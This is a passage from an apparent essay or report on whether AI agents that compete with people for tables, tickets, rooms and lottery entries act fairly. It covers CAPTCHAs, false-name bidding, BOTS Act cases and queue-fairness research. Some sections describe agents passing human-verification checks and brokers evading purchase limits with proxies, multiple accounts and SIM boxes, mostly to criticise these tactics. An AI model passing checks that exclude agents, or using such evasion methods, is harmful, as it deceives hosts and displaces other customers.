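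Another reply, which doesn't depend on whether checks work, is that a puzzle an agent can solve may still be a sign that the host wants only people. Similarly, a knee-high fence keeps nobody out, but everyone understands that it marks private land. Google's phrase "even if you are capable" fits this reply, since being able to solve the puzzle has no bearing on whether the host wants the agent there.

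Checks often give less clear notice than fences, though. Cloudflare offers its check free to any website, so a restaurant may have one without having thought about diners' agents. An invisible check gives nobody notice. When an agent meets a visible one, its principal may never learn of it unless the agent stops and reports it.

Still, the meaning of a box labelled "verify you are human" is clear enough. Like the wait at noon, it may be a nuisance that the host should remove, but that hardly excuses one diner's agent for passing the check while other diners put up with it. An agent that is unsure what a check is for can hand it to its principal, who can find out whether the host allows agents. A blind diner has a much better excuse for letting an agent solve a picture puzzle, since the check was supposed to let her in.

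## False identities and purchase limits

A reseller whose software passes a human-verification check can still buy only as many tickets as the host allows each customer. To buy more, the reseller has to pose as someone else. Most allocation rules depend on counting each person once. A queue gives each person one place, a lottery gives each person one entry, and a ticket seller may let each person buy six tickets. These rules fail if the host can't tell that twenty apparent customers are the same person.

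### Queues, lotteries and auctions with extra names

Suppose a concert limits each person to six tickets. Someone who joins the queue under twenty names can buy 120 tickets, and everyone who arrives later stands nineteen places further back. The buyer doesn't need to be faster than anyone else to do this.

Being fast doesn't help in a lottery, so the obvious way to cheat is to enter under extra names. If 1,000 people enter a lottery for one table, each has a 0.1% chance. If one of them enters under ten names, that person's chance rises to 10 in 1,009, or 0.99%. In general, k names give about k times the chance, as long as k is small compared with the number of entries. Each honest entrant's chance falls only from 0.1% to 0.099%, which nobody would notice. With 1,000 names, the same person would have a 50% chance, and everyone else's would be halved.

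Bidding under a second name is a bigger risk in auctions that sell several items at once than in an ordinary auction for one item, where it can only push the price up. Suppose a music school rents out a practice room for two consecutive hours, A and B. Each hour is worth $6 to Gita. Hal needs both, so the pair is worth $8 to him and a single hour is worth nothing.

The school uses a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction. Bidders state what the hours are worth to them, the school chooses the allocation with the highest total stated value, and each winner pays an amount equal to the loss they cause the other bidders. Gita wins both hours because her $12 is more than Hal's $8. If she hadn't bid, Hal would have gotten a room worth $8 to him, so she pays $8.

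Now suppose Gita bids for hour A as herself and for hour B as "Greta". Without Gita's bid, the school would give Hal both hours, which he values at $8. With it, the other bidders get only $6 in value, because Greta gets hour B. Gita's bid therefore costs the others $2, so she pays $2, and by the same calculation she pays another $2 as Greta. She gets both hours for $4 instead of $8, and the school receives $4 less.

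Hal would have lost either way. But if each hour were worth only $3 to Gita, Hal should win, because the pair would be worth $6 to her and $8 to him. If Gita and "Greta" still bid $6 each, they win and pay $4 in total. Gita gains $2, and Hal loses the room even though it was worth more to him. Under one name, the same inflated bids would have cost her $8, so she would have had no reason to make them.

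The computer scientists Makoto Yokoo, Yuko Sakurai and Shigeo Matsubara call a procedure false-name-proof if nobody can gain by taking part under several names. In 2004 they proved that no false-name-proof auction for several goods can always give the goods to the people who value them most. The school could prevent Gita's trick by selling the two hours only as a pair. But if two different musicians each wanted one hour at $6, Hal's $8 bid would beat each of theirs, although the two musicians together valued the room at $12.

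In 2002, the computer scientist John Douceur named the use of many false identities the Sybil attack. He showed that a system can almost never rule out such attacks unless a central authority vouches for each identity. A host could instead set every visitor a task at the same moment, but a visitor with ten times the usual resources could then pass as ten people. If the host tests visitors at different times, one visitor can reuse the same resources to pass as any number of people. CAPTCHAs relied on human attention as the scarce resource, but a principal with many AI agents no longer has to supply it. This is one reason ticket sellers also check phone numbers and bank cards, which third parties issue, and why some researchers want personhood credentials.

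### What American ticket law forbids

The U.S. *Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016* (BOTS Act) forbids people to "circumvent" security measures, access controls and other technical controls on a ticket seller's website. The ban covers only controls that the seller uses to enforce posted purchase limits or posted rules about the order of purchase. The Act also forbids anyone to sell tickets obtained this way if they took part in the circumvention, could have controlled it, or should have known about it.

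The Act does not mention speed. It mentions software only in two exceptions, for investigators and security researchers. It applies only to events at venues that hold more than 200 people, so it does not cover restaurant tables or most gym classes.

A narrower bill, the *Better On-line Ticket Sales Act of 2016*, had passed the House of Representatives that September. It would have banned using circumvention software to break a seller's posted limits, including limits on how often someone could buy. It would not have applied to a broker who hired people to do this by hand. The version that became law in December covers both methods.

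An AI agent that logs in as its principal and gets two tickets because it was first has not violated the Act. If it had to solve a CAPTCHA that the seller uses to protect the order of the queue, that might count as circumvention, and the Act has no exception for someone who wants only two seats. The first offence also does not require resale, so a father who poses as a second customer to get a seventh seat for a birthday party may well be breaking the law.

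### Brokers who used people

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, enforces the Act. In the first cases under the Act, in 2021, the FTC accused three New York brokers of using software to buy tens of thousands of tickets. The brokers settled for more than $31 million, of which they had to pay $3.7 million.

In August 2025 the FTC sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland broker. It alleges that the company bought at least 379,776 tickets from Ticketmaster in just over a year, for nearly $57 million, through thousands of accounts in invented or borrowed names. The company allegedly used SIM boxes, devices that hold many SIM cards, to receive the codes that Ticketmaster sends to verify customers. For one Taylor Swift concert with a six-ticket limit, it allegedly bought 273 tickets through 49 accounts, an average of 5.6 each, so a seller who checked one account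 at a time might have seen nothing wrong.

Key Investment Group replied in its *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that it "does not use bots" and that the BOTS Act applies only to people who do. Chief Judge George Russell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland rejected this argument in his *Memorandum Opinion* of April 2026. He pointed out that the Act applies to "any person", that its text never uses the word "bots", and that a law's title cannot narrow its text. He added that the harm could be caused by bots, the people who write them, or "individuals who work in concert to recreate what bots otherwise accomplish".

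Two senators, including Marsha Blackburn, who had drafted the law, told the court in a brief that they had not meant to stop only bots. They described the root problem as scalpers who "did not play by the rules". The House bill also suggests that the law reaches beyond bots, because Congress could have adopted its wording about software but passed a law without that limit. Russell did not rely on the House bill.

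The ruling only lets the case continue. Russell had to assume that the FTC's allegations were true, and the agency still has to prove them. The Daily Record's *Taylor Swift Eras ticket markup case* reports that he also let the company's own suit against the FTC go ahead.

Two later cases also involve people hired to buy tickets. In July 2026 the FTC accused Elite Events, a broker in Georgia, of exceeding the purchase limit at 2,431 events, buying 86,869 tickets to them, and making over $3.5 million from resales. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026), Elite recruited hundreds of these buyers, called "pullers", many of them in Egypt or the Philippines. One puller allegedly opened 28 Ticketmaster accounts with 28 email addresses. Special browsers allegedly let the same buyer join a queue several times, as if from different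 places.

AJC's *Georgia firm faces FTC fine for reselling tickets to Megan Moroney, Metallica* (2026) reports that Elite settled without admitting or denying any of this. The settlement sets a penalty of more than $10.7 million, but the company and its two owners will pay only $300,000 unless they turn out to have lied about their finances. The $300,000 is less than a tenth of the alleged profit and may not deter other brokers much. The FTC also obtained a permanent ban that prevents them from using several accounts to get around purchase limits or paying for tickets in anyone else's name.

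The complaint against REPS & Company, a San Diego broker, followed on 15 October 2026 and is far larger. The government alleges that REPS has bought more than 18.5 million tickets since 2022, spending over $1.3 billion and making at least $120.8 million in profit, ConsumerAffairs reports. It allegedly exceeded ticket limits at 83,500 or more events. Complex's *Ticket Broker Used 1,300 Accounts to Make $833K Off One Beyoncé Concert* reports the allegation that REPS bought 7,624 tickets to a single show, where the limit was between four and eight per customer. EURweb's *Beyoncé Fans Targeted in Alleged $120M Ticket Resale Scheme, According to Feds* reports the allegations that its workers ran an average of 19 accounts each and that 40 accounts were in one person's name. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

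AI agents could make this business cheaper. In its advertisements, Elite promised pullers $400 to $600 in a good week for 80 to 120 tickets, or about $5 a ticket, and an agent could presumably do the clicking for a few cents. A broker would still need names, phone numbers and cards for all the accounts, and agents reduce those costs much less.

### European and British rules

The European Union and Britain also have rules about buying more tickets than a seller allows, but theirs concern software.

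| | United States | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | Circumventing a control that enforces posted limits or order rules, or selling the tickets | Reselling tickets that a trader bought by using automated means to get round limits or other purchase rules | Using software to buy more tickets than the limit allows |
| Covers buying by hand | Yes, according to the Maryland court | No | No |
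| Covers a buyer who keeps the tickets | Yes | No | Not without a motive of financial gain |

The EU rule is on the EU's list of commercial practices that are always unfair, and has applied since May 2022. The British rule dates from 2018 and makes the conduct a criminal offence. Key Investment Group's argument about bots would have been much stronger under either rule, although a British court might decide that a browser built for running many accounts counts as forbidden software.

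British prosecutors can also use general fraud law. In 2020 a jury in Leeds convicted two resellers, Peter Hunter and David Smith, who had used software and many false identities to get past ticket limits. Fraud law covers deceiving the seller, which a person can do without software.

The American approach fits the unfairness better, because a broker who takes 300 tickets under fifty names leaves 300 fewer for fans whether the broker hired fifty people or ran fifty programs. All three sets of rules allow an agent to buy two tickets in its principal's own name without bypassing any control, even if it gets them before anyone else.

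The BOTS Act prohibits circumventing ticket purchase limits, which does not always involve a false name. Some of Elite's pullers opened accounts in their own names. Each looked like a separate customer, but Elite chose the tickets, paid for them and resold them, so checking the pullers' passports would not have exposed the deception.

Hosts also differ on whether a limit applies to a person or a household. Ticketmaster requires each account to belong to a different individual, while AXS, another ticket seller, warns that its limits may apply to a customer or a household. A married couple whose agent buys four tickets on each of their accounts could be within a per-person limit but over a household limit, without having lied to anyone. That seems a minor offence at worst, and one that a clearer notice would mostly prevent.

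### Limits that the seller does not enforce

Key Investment Group has a better argument than the one about bots. It says Ticketmaster has known about and approved of its methods since at least 2018. In its own suit, Key Investment Group (2025) objects that the FTC would apply the Act whether or not Ticketmaster enforces its limits. It argues that if a seller posts a limit for show but lets brokers exceed it, there is no real limit to circumvent.

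The FTC has given this some support. In September 2025 it sued Ticketmaster and its owner, Live Nation, for letting brokers exceed ticket limits that Ticketmaster publicly called strict. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sues Live Nation and Ticketmaster for Deceptive Pricing Tactics* reports the allegation that an internal review found five brokers held 6,345 accounts and 246,407 tickets between them. Houghton's *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules* (2026) reports that the agency also alleges executives deliberately avoided stronger measures against bots. A federal judge in California let the case proceed in September 2026.

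Ticketmaster denies wrongdoing. It says it has spent more than $1 billion fighting scalping since 2010 and blocked nearly 260 million bot attempts a day in 2025. Its lawyers also point out that a seller with no limits and no defences could not be liable under the Act, so punishing sellers whose defences fail might lead them to drop their limits (Houghton, 2026, *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act*). The company benefits from this argument, but the incentive is real.

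Russell told the brokers that the Act's reach "does not depend on how vigorously a ticket issuer enforces its policies". He deferred the question of whether Ticketmaster had condoned what Key Investment Group did. That question is separate because a seller can enforce its rules weakly without agreeing to let buyers break them. Condoning involves some agreement, as when a seller knowingly helps certain buyers get around the rules.

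Even if Ticketmaster agreed, that would mainly settle the matter between Ticketmaster and the broker, and ordinary fans were still subject to the limit. According to the complaint against Elite, Ticketmaster's menu offers a customer no more tickets than the limit allows, so a fan with one account could not have exceeded it. John and Millum's duty of fair play applies better here than to the race for a table at noon. Some fans who wanted eight tickets bought only six under a scheme meant to leave more for everyone, and the brokers bought the tickets those fans had left.

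A secret exemption also differs from the tables Resy kept for Platinum card holders, because Resy's customers could find out about those. If the allegations against Ticketmaster are true, it wronged fans too, by asking them to respect a limit it didn't apply to its largest customers.

The brokers' alleged methods don't suggest that they thought the limits were imaginary. Elite's trainers told new pullers to "use proxies and multiple browsers to avoid blocks", and one of its owners wrote that accounts were "getting busted". Key Investment Group could answer that it had a different understanding with Ticketmaster, and the evidence may support that. But its argument would fully excuse the brokers only if Ticketmaster had told everyone that the limit no longer applied, so that any fan could also have opened a second account.

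## Whether scale alone can make a permitted tactic unfair

Many hosts post no limits. Suppose a restaurant with no rule against software lists cancelled tables on its website as they come free. An AI agent that checks the page every five seconds, in its principal's name, breaks no rule and deceives nobody. It is hard to see why this should become unfair because 4,999 other agents are doing the same, even though people who refresh the page by hand would then almost never get a table.

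### Three ways to have 5,000 agents

Suppose 100 people each refresh the page about once a minute, at random moments, and whoever looks first after a table appears gets it. Each look is then like a lottery ticket for the table. A person gets about one ticket a minute, while an agent that checks every five seconds gets 12.

| Agents watching | Their requests per second | One person's chance of a given table | Tables that go to the 100 people |
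|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 in 100 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 in 112 | 89% |
| 100 | 20 | 1 in 1,300 | 8% |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 60,100 | 0.2% |

A single agent costs each person very little. With 5,000 agents, all 100 people together get about one table in 600.

If one reseller runs all 5,000 agents, the reseller takes nearly every table that appears. If 5,000 diners run one agent each, the tables go to different diners, each with about a 1 in 5,000 chance at any one table. People who refresh by hand do equally badly either way, so their loss can't explain why the reseller's conduct seems worse. A better explanation is that the reseller takes far more than one person's share and could stop all 5,000 agents alone.

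Scale can also mean many copies of one model acting alike, which may help the people they compete with. If all 5,000 agents checked at the same instant every five seconds, they would notice a new table no sooner than one agent would. The 100 people would again get about 89% of the tables, although the website would have to handle 5,000 requests at once. If ten restaurants each had one free table and every agent asked for the same one, nine tables would be left for other people until the unsuccessful agents tried again.

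### What if everyone felt free to do it?

People often object to picking flowers in a public park by asking what would happen if everybody did it. Philosophers call this universalization, and Kant made it central to his ethics. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, suggest that people really ask what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. By that test it isn't wrong to become a dentist, even though society would collapse if everyone did, because most people feel free to become dentists and don't want to.

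They tested this with a story about 20 holidaymakers who fish in a lake. A new hook catches many more fish. It does no harm if fewer than three people use it, but if more than seven do, the fish will be gone by the end of the summer. One of the 20, John, wants to use it. In one version, nobody else is interested. In the other, the other 19 would like to use the hook but have decided against it because they worry about the fish. In both versions, John knows that he will be the only one using it, so he will do no harm. Even so, only 44% of participants found it acceptable for him to use the hook when everyone else was interested, compared with 76% when nobody else was.

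In another experiment, all the holidaymakers were interested in using the hook, but again only John would use it. When no number of hooks could harm the fish, 93% of participants found it acceptable for him to do so, compared with 51% when more than five hooks would have destroyed the stock.

Not everyone reasons this way. When Levine and colleagues showed each participant several versions, 55% accepted John's hook in all of them and 18% in none. The other 27% changed their answers, mostly when the number of interested people reached a dangerous level.

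*When it is not out of line to get out of line* (Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) studied something closer to a booking queue. Forty-nine people saw 39 scenes from a computer game in which eight characters queue for water and one leaves the line to get it sooner. Everyone accepted this in at least some scenes. For 64% of the participants, judgments depended partly on what would happen if all eight characters felt free to leave the line. Actual harm also mattered, such as whether the character who left made others finish later. *How universal is universalization?* points out that the evidence on rule-breaking comes from English-speaking residents of the United States.

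These experiments show how some people reason, but not whether that reasoning is right. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* explains one defence of universalization, which is that it resembles asking what rule everyone could agree to. But universalization counts more clearly against the hook than against the agent. If everyone felt free to use the hook, the fish would run out. If everyone felt free to use an agent to book cancelled tables, there would be as many tables as before and somebody would eat at each of them. To use this argument against agents, a critic would have to find something they would overload, such as a small booking site that cannot handle 1,000 requests a second.

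The argument also makes fairness depend on how many people want the same thing. An agent that watches a half-empty bistro's page passes the test because few other people would bother to send one, but the same agent might fail at a famous steakhouse. That seems reasonable, and a diner can more easily guess that a restaurant is popular than find out how many agents are watching its page.

### Harms too small to notice

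The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that people make mistakes when they ignore very small effects. He imagined a thousand torturers, each of whom causes one victim severe pain by turning a switch a thousand times. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand victims' machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse.

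Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if that act alone makes no noticeable difference. In his account, it matters that each person knows enough others will join in. Unlike universalization, this reasoning gives no reason to condemn John, who knows that nobody else will use the hook.

At the cancellation page, adding one agent to 5,000 changes a person's chance of getting a table from 1 in 60,100 to 1 in 60,112. Nobody could notice this change, but by Parfit's reasoning that doesn't excuse adding the agent. However, the victims in his example had a strong claim not to be tortured, while diners have no claim to a table. His argument shows that a diner who uses an agent shares responsibility for the agents' total effect, but not that this effect wrongs anyone.

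American privacy law offers a different reason to think that quantity matters. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), investigators had obtained phone-company records with 12,898 location points for Timothy Carpenter's phone over 127 days. Police may follow a suspect along public roads without a warrant, but the Supreme Court decided, five to four, that they generally need one for records like these. The majority reasoned that following a person for months used to be so difficult and expensive that police rarely did it, so people could reasonably expect not to be tracked that way. Phone records had made it cheap and easy, and let police look back at movements from before they suspected anyone.

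Following someone for a long time was expensive, and that had protected people's privacy, much as boredom and the need for sleep limit how long diners watch a booking page. *Carpenter* therefore supports the idea that permission to do something occasionally by hand may not extend to doing it constantly by machine. It gives weaker support for calling agents unfair, because the Court was protecting people from their government, and an agent that watches for cancelled tables learns nothing private about anyone. The case also concerned one party that collected everything, which is more like a reseller with 5,000 agents than 5,000 diners.

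### The case for blaming the rule

People who think scale makes no difference can argue that if one agent wrongs nobody, 5,000 agents doing the same thing wrong nobody either. They blame the rule that gives tables to whoever looks most often. They think the host should change that rule and that any limit should apply equally to everyone, including those who had agents first.

They can add that a diner cannot see how many others have sent agents. If 20 agents watch on Tuesday and 5,000 on Wednesday, her agent would become unfair overnight without her doing or learning anything. Switching it off would also achieve almost nothing, because each person's chance would improve only from 1 in 60,100 to 1 in 60,088, and any table she gave up would almost certainly go to somebody else's agent.

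This argument explains part of what is wrong at the lake. Two people can safely use the new hook, so the holidaymakers could draw lots for two permits each summer. That would be fairer than relying on conscience, where John gets the extra fish because he has fewer scruples than his neighbours. But if nobody sets a limit in time, the fish die, and an eighth person who knowingly starts using the hook can hardly use the lack of a rule as an excuse.

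A restaurant's tables, unlike the fish, are available again next week. If the host takes a month to change its rule, some people miss a dinner, but the host can then fix the problem for everyone. So it is reasonable to leave the problem to the host when the harm is small and temporary, but much less so for urgent medical appointments, where a month of bad allocation could do lasting damage.

### Nearly every ticket in a Texas lottery

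Lotto Texas players pay $1 to pick six numbers out of 54, which gives 25.8 million possible combinations. The World Lottery Association's *Bulk Sales & Unregulated Courier Services* (2025) warns that bulk buying becomes almost sure to pay when a jackpot exceeds the cost of buying every combination. In April 2023 the jackpot reached $95 million. The Texas Tribune (2025) reports that one group printed 99% of the combinations in 72 hours.

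The group bought its tickets through shops that had asked the state lottery for dozens of extra ticket terminals, requests the lottery commission did not flag. Texas Lottery's *$95 Million Lotto Texas® Jackpot-Winning Ticket Sold in Colleyville* (2023) lists the top shops' sales for the draw. The top four sold $25.9 million worth of tickets in total, and the fifth sold $230,541. The Texas Tribune puts the group's spending at over $25 million and its winnings at $54 million after taxes. Fortune (2025) reports that the payment was $57.8 million and went to a company called Rook TX.

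Someone who bought a single ticket still had a 1 in 25.8 million chance of matching all six numbers, but would almost certainly have had to share the jackpot with the group. If nobody had won, the money would have rolled over to the next draw, so later players lost their chance at it too. Each of the group's tickets was the same as anyone else's, and the group didn't need false names to get around a purchase limit. The harm came from one buyer holding nearly all the tickets, so this is a good example of scale mattering by itself.

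Texas changed the rule two years later. According to The Texas Tribune's *Texas Lottery Commission to be disbanded as state game gets new restrictions* (2025), players may now buy up to 100 tickets at a time, in person and during store hours. Anyone who sells tickets online or through an app risks up to a year in jail. At that limit of 100, buying every combination would take about 258,000 purchases.

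People who blame the rule would approve of the limit because it applies to everyone. But it came too late for the players of 2023, and it stopped people who bought five tickets at a time from ordering them on their phones.

### Hotel guests who cancel and rebook

Hotel prices sometimes fall after a guest has booked. A guest who booked at €140 a night and notices that the price has dropped to €125 can make a new booking and cancel the old one, if cancellation is free. In *Cancel, rebook, save*, Kmiecik and Antonio measured how often this happens, using nearly two million reservations at 628 Portuguese properties from 2022 to 2024. They looked for a cancellation and a cheaper booking within a minute of each other, for the same hotel, arrival date and number of guests.

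The study found 18,519 rebookings, or 0.94% of reservations. They saved an average of €67 each, which went to the guest or sometimes to the travel agent who rebooked for them. The savings totaled €1.24 million, less than 0.2% of the value of all the reservations. The share of reservations that were rebooked rose from 0.67% in 2022 to 1.09% in 2024. These figures are probably too low, because they count only rebookings made within a one-minute window, which suits automated services but misses guests who take longer.

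Hotels can tolerate rebooking at this level. At 50 times the rate and the same average saving, they would lose about €62 million, or 8.5% of the value of the reservations. They would presumably respond by ending free cancellation or refusing to cut prices late. Kmiecik and Antonio already recommend limits on late price cuts. Guests who had never rebooked would lose something too. Rebooking is much closer to the fishing lake than the restaurant page is, because it could destroy the generous terms that make it possible.

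A guest who rebooks only accepts what the hotel offers, and the hotel can change its terms. Holding several rooms at once is worse for other travellers. The advisory firm Trusted Agents' *Free Cancellation Was Built for Humans* (2026) predicts that agents will book early, keep shopping, and cancel the weaker bookings at the last moment. People get tired and worry that they will forget to cancel, so they do this less. If 100 travellers each held five rooms, a town with 500 rooms would look full, and a traveller without an agent might give up and go elsewhere. This is only a prediction, but the tactic it describes doesn't require anyone to lie or break a rule.

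Job applications show how small burdens on someone else can add up. Shahidi and colleagues argue that if agents make tailored applications easy to produce, it can make sense for each applicant to send more of them, while employers face higher screening costs and find it harder to pick the right person. The average Freelancer.com job attracted 34 more applications after language models spread. At two minutes each, an employer would need more than an hour to read them. Each application takes some of the employer's time, so the claim that no single act does any harm is false here. It is more doubtful that taking two minutes of an employer's time is a wrong, since the employer invited applications.

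### When copies of one model choose alike

Copies of one AI model have trouble choosing differently from each other. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 AI models for answers such as the name of a city, and rewarded them for differing from another player. Two copies of the same model gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for two people. Pairs of different models matched less often than copies did.

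Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, tested the effect on a shared resource. Each day, 50 copies of a GPT model chose between two identical roads. Each road took 20 minutes plus a delay that grew with its share of the drivers, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. When the agents heard which road had been less crowded the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes. The experimenters then added a sentence warning that many drivers were likely to see the same tip and switch. About 96% of the agents now took the same road, avoiding the nearly empty one, and the average rose to 95 minutes. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone, but hardly any did, even after 100 rounds.

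People who shared the roads with the agents benefited from this. In groups of 15 agents and five people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44, because the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. If the journeys had been real, the agents' own principals would have had reason to complain. The result depends on the model. Claude and Gemini models also tended to avoid the recommended road, but did not get stuck on the other one.

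Agents acting alike would hurt people more in a market where agents and people all want the same popular product. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) cites early evidence that shopping agents concentrate demand on a few products, though this concentration may not last because sellers can respond. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) found that agents in a simulated freight market made extremely similar choices on the first day, but whether their choices stayed similar depended on the market's institutions.

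*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that if employers all use one algorithm to choose among applicants, about as many people end up without a job as if they had used different ones, because the number of jobs is the same. This is also a reason to worry less about agents that choose restaurants, as long as the less popular tables also fill. If thousands of agents compete for one table while others stay empty, fewer people eat out and nobody benefits.

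### Who should hold back

A reseller with 5,000 agents knows how many there are and can turn them off, so the reseller clearly has a duty to hold back. A diner with one agent has much less control over the total. She should obey any limit the host posts, and she shouldn't tell her agent to check more often than she needs. But she shouldn't have to give up her agent because of what thousands of strangers are doing, at least when only a dinner is at stake.

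Hosts are better placed, because they choose the rule and can see how many requests arrive. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that if the agents of well-resourced users keep taking scarce appointment slots, the platform could cap how many each user gets or introduce priority queues. A cap stops a reseller who uses one account, but does nothing about 5,000 diners who each want one table. To deal with those diners, the host would have to change how it chooses among people within the limit. A host also sees only its own page, so it may not know that the same agents are holding rooms at four other hotels.

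Only a developer can see what all copies of its agent are doing and change them together, and small changes can have large effects. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) describes three agents that shared a resource with room for one. They overloaded it 25% of the time when their instructions gave them cautious personalities, and 89% of the time when the instructions made them optimistic. If each agent had decided by coin flip, they would have overloaded it half the time.

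Developers can also make copies behave differently from one another. In Ezaki and colleagues' *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each needed one of two servers, one with room for six jobs and the other with room for two. Four of the five models tested sent nearly every request to the larger server, so about six of a possible eight jobs got done. The experimenters then gave each agent a different random number, without saying what it was for. Two of the models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, then completed an average of 7.25 jobs. Two others hardly changed, so developers would have to test what works for their own models.

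This kind of change is easy to ask of a developer, because it helps the developer's own users and takes nothing from anyone else. It is harder to ask for a change in how agents check the cancellation page. The developer could check the page once every five seconds for all 5,000 diners and offer any table it found to one of them at random. The restaurant's website would then receive one request every five seconds instead of 5,000, and the 100 people refreshing by hand would again get about 89% of the tables. But the developer's users would get only 11%, down from nearly all, and some would switch to an agent that checked separately for each user. The developer would also be deciding by lottery which of its users could book another company's tables.

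If only one developer restrained its booking agents, the main effect would be that other companies' agents got the tables its users would have booked. Its duty to restrain them is much stronger if the restaurant asks every developer to do the same, because its users' competitors would then be giving up the same advantage.

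## What people judge unfair, and what they do when a machine acts for them

Many arguments about AI agents rely on what people already think is fair. For example, anyone who compares an agent to a queue-jumper assumes that most people object to queue-jumping, and psychologists have tested this in real queues.

### Pushing into a queue

In the spring of 1978, students of the psychologist Stanley Milgram cut into 129 queues at railway stations, betting shops and other places in New York. Milgram and colleagues published the results in 1986. According to Dean's *Do You Challenge Queue-Jumpers and Line-Cutters?*, each student stepped in behind the third person, said "Excuse me, I'd like to get in here" and faced forward. The student left after a minute, or sooner if somebody protested.

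In the simplest version, with one intruder, somebody objected in 54% of the queues, with even a dirty look counted as an objection. When two students pushed in together, somebody objected in 91%. *If others jump to the queue front, how long I will wait?* (Krawczyk, Gronek and colleagues, 2014) reproduces the figures for each position in the queue.

| Position | Objected to one intruder | Objected to two intruders |
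|---|---|---|
| Directly in front of the intruder | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| First behind | 36.4% | 86.9% |
| Second behind | 14.3% | 43.5% |
| Third behind | 0% | 9.1% |

Everyone behind an intruder waits the same extra time, so lost time can't explain why the first of them objected so much more often than the third. The person in front of the intruder lost nothing, but still objected in about a fifth of the queues. This is some evidence that people defend the queue as well as their own place in it, though each column comes from only 22 or 23 queues.

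In other trials, members of Milgram's team stood in the queue and ignored the intruder who stepped in front of them. When two of these team members stood behind a single intruder, nobody further back objected. Milgram thought people had good reasons to keep quiet, because someone who challenged an intruder could lose their own place and a fight would delay everyone.

Silence is therefore weak evidence that people approve, and it is even weaker online. A diner who loses a table can't see who took it, and nobody stands directly behind an AI agent in line and feels responsible for speaking up.

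### Overtaking and waiting

Richard Larson, who studied queues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 1987 that people's feelings about a queue may depend less on how long they wait than on whether later arrivals get served first. He called being overtaken in this way a social injustice. He relied largely on anecdotes and case histories, but later experiments support his argument.

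Bernd Schmitt, Laurette Dubé and France Leclerc (1992) had someone cut in line at the ticket counters of Grand Central station in New York. The person directly behind objected in 37% of trials when nobody else was waiting, and in 60% when two more people stood behind. When the intruder pretended to be joining a friend further up, the rates were only 10% and 13%, although the delay was the same. Each condition had just 30 trials, but the difference between a stranger and a supposed friend is large.

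The researchers also asked about delays that the business itself caused, such as a bank teller closing for a break. Leclerc told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that people generally didn't mind these delays much, because they attributed them to a business rule. This fits the view that the host decides what is fair. Diners may mind less if a restaurant openly accepts agents than if a rival diner quietly uses one.

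Fans of the band U2, who wait overnight for places near the stage, seem to care about the order of the whole queue. Helweg-Larsen and LoMonaco (2008), in *Queuing Among U2 Fans*, asked them to react to imagined intrusions. Jarrett (2008), in *What U2 fans think about queue jumpers*, reports that someone cutting in behind fans upset them as much as someone cutting in ahead. Fans may also have had a selfish reason to object, since a queue that lets in one intruder may soon let in more.

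People seem to be more tolerant of hired stand-ins than of paid priority. In three experiments reported in *Not All Lines Are Skipped Equally* (Althenayyan, Ülkü and colleagues, 2025), customers were more satisfied with a queue when another person had hired a line-sitter to wait for them than when that person had bought access to an express line. A likely reason is that a line-sitter waits in order of arrival, while an express customer overtakes people who came earlier.

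An agent that watches a page for weeks is rather like a line-sitter. The comparison is weaker when booking opens at noon and the agent beats people who were at their keyboards ten minutes early. They may well feel that it overtook them, although the restaurant never gave them a place in a queue.

Strangers keep order in queues even though they will probably never meet again. *The Social Norms of Waiting in Line* (2017) explains this by reciprocity: people cooperate with those who cooperate and punish those who don't, often more harshly than the offence deserves. If that is right, diners who believe that everyone else has an agent will feel less reason not to use one.

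### A queue, a lottery or an auction

*Fairness and the Assumptions of Economics* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1986) reports a telephone survey that asked 191 adults in the Vancouver area about a football team with too few tickets for its next game. The team could auction the tickets, draw names in a lottery, or sell them first come, first served.

| Method | Called it the most fair | Called it the least fair |
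|---|---|---|
| Queue | 68% | 7% |
| Lottery | 28% | 18% |
| Auction | 4% | 75% |

Economists would rank the three in the opposite order for efficiency, because an auction gives the tickets to the people who will pay the most, while a queue wastes everybody's time.

People will also give up money to act on such judgments. Kahneman and colleagues asked 161 Cornell students to divide $20 with an anonymous classmate, either evenly or by keeping $18, and 76% divided it evenly. The students then chose whether to share $10 equally with another classmate who had divided the money evenly, or $12 equally with one who had kept $18. Although it cost them a dollar, 74% chose the classmate who had divided evenly. A restaurant that auctioned its tables might therefore lose customers who could afford to bid but thought the auction unfair.

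The Vancouver survey is forty years old and covered one kind of ticket in one city. Support for queues may also depend on believing that everyone has time to wait. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study in which participants judged the fairness of giving food assistance only to people who came to a government office in person. They rated this as less fair when they learned that some applicants worked during office hours. People might similarly think less of a queue if they were told that some of their rivals have agents and so don't have to wait.

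### Judgments about people who use agents

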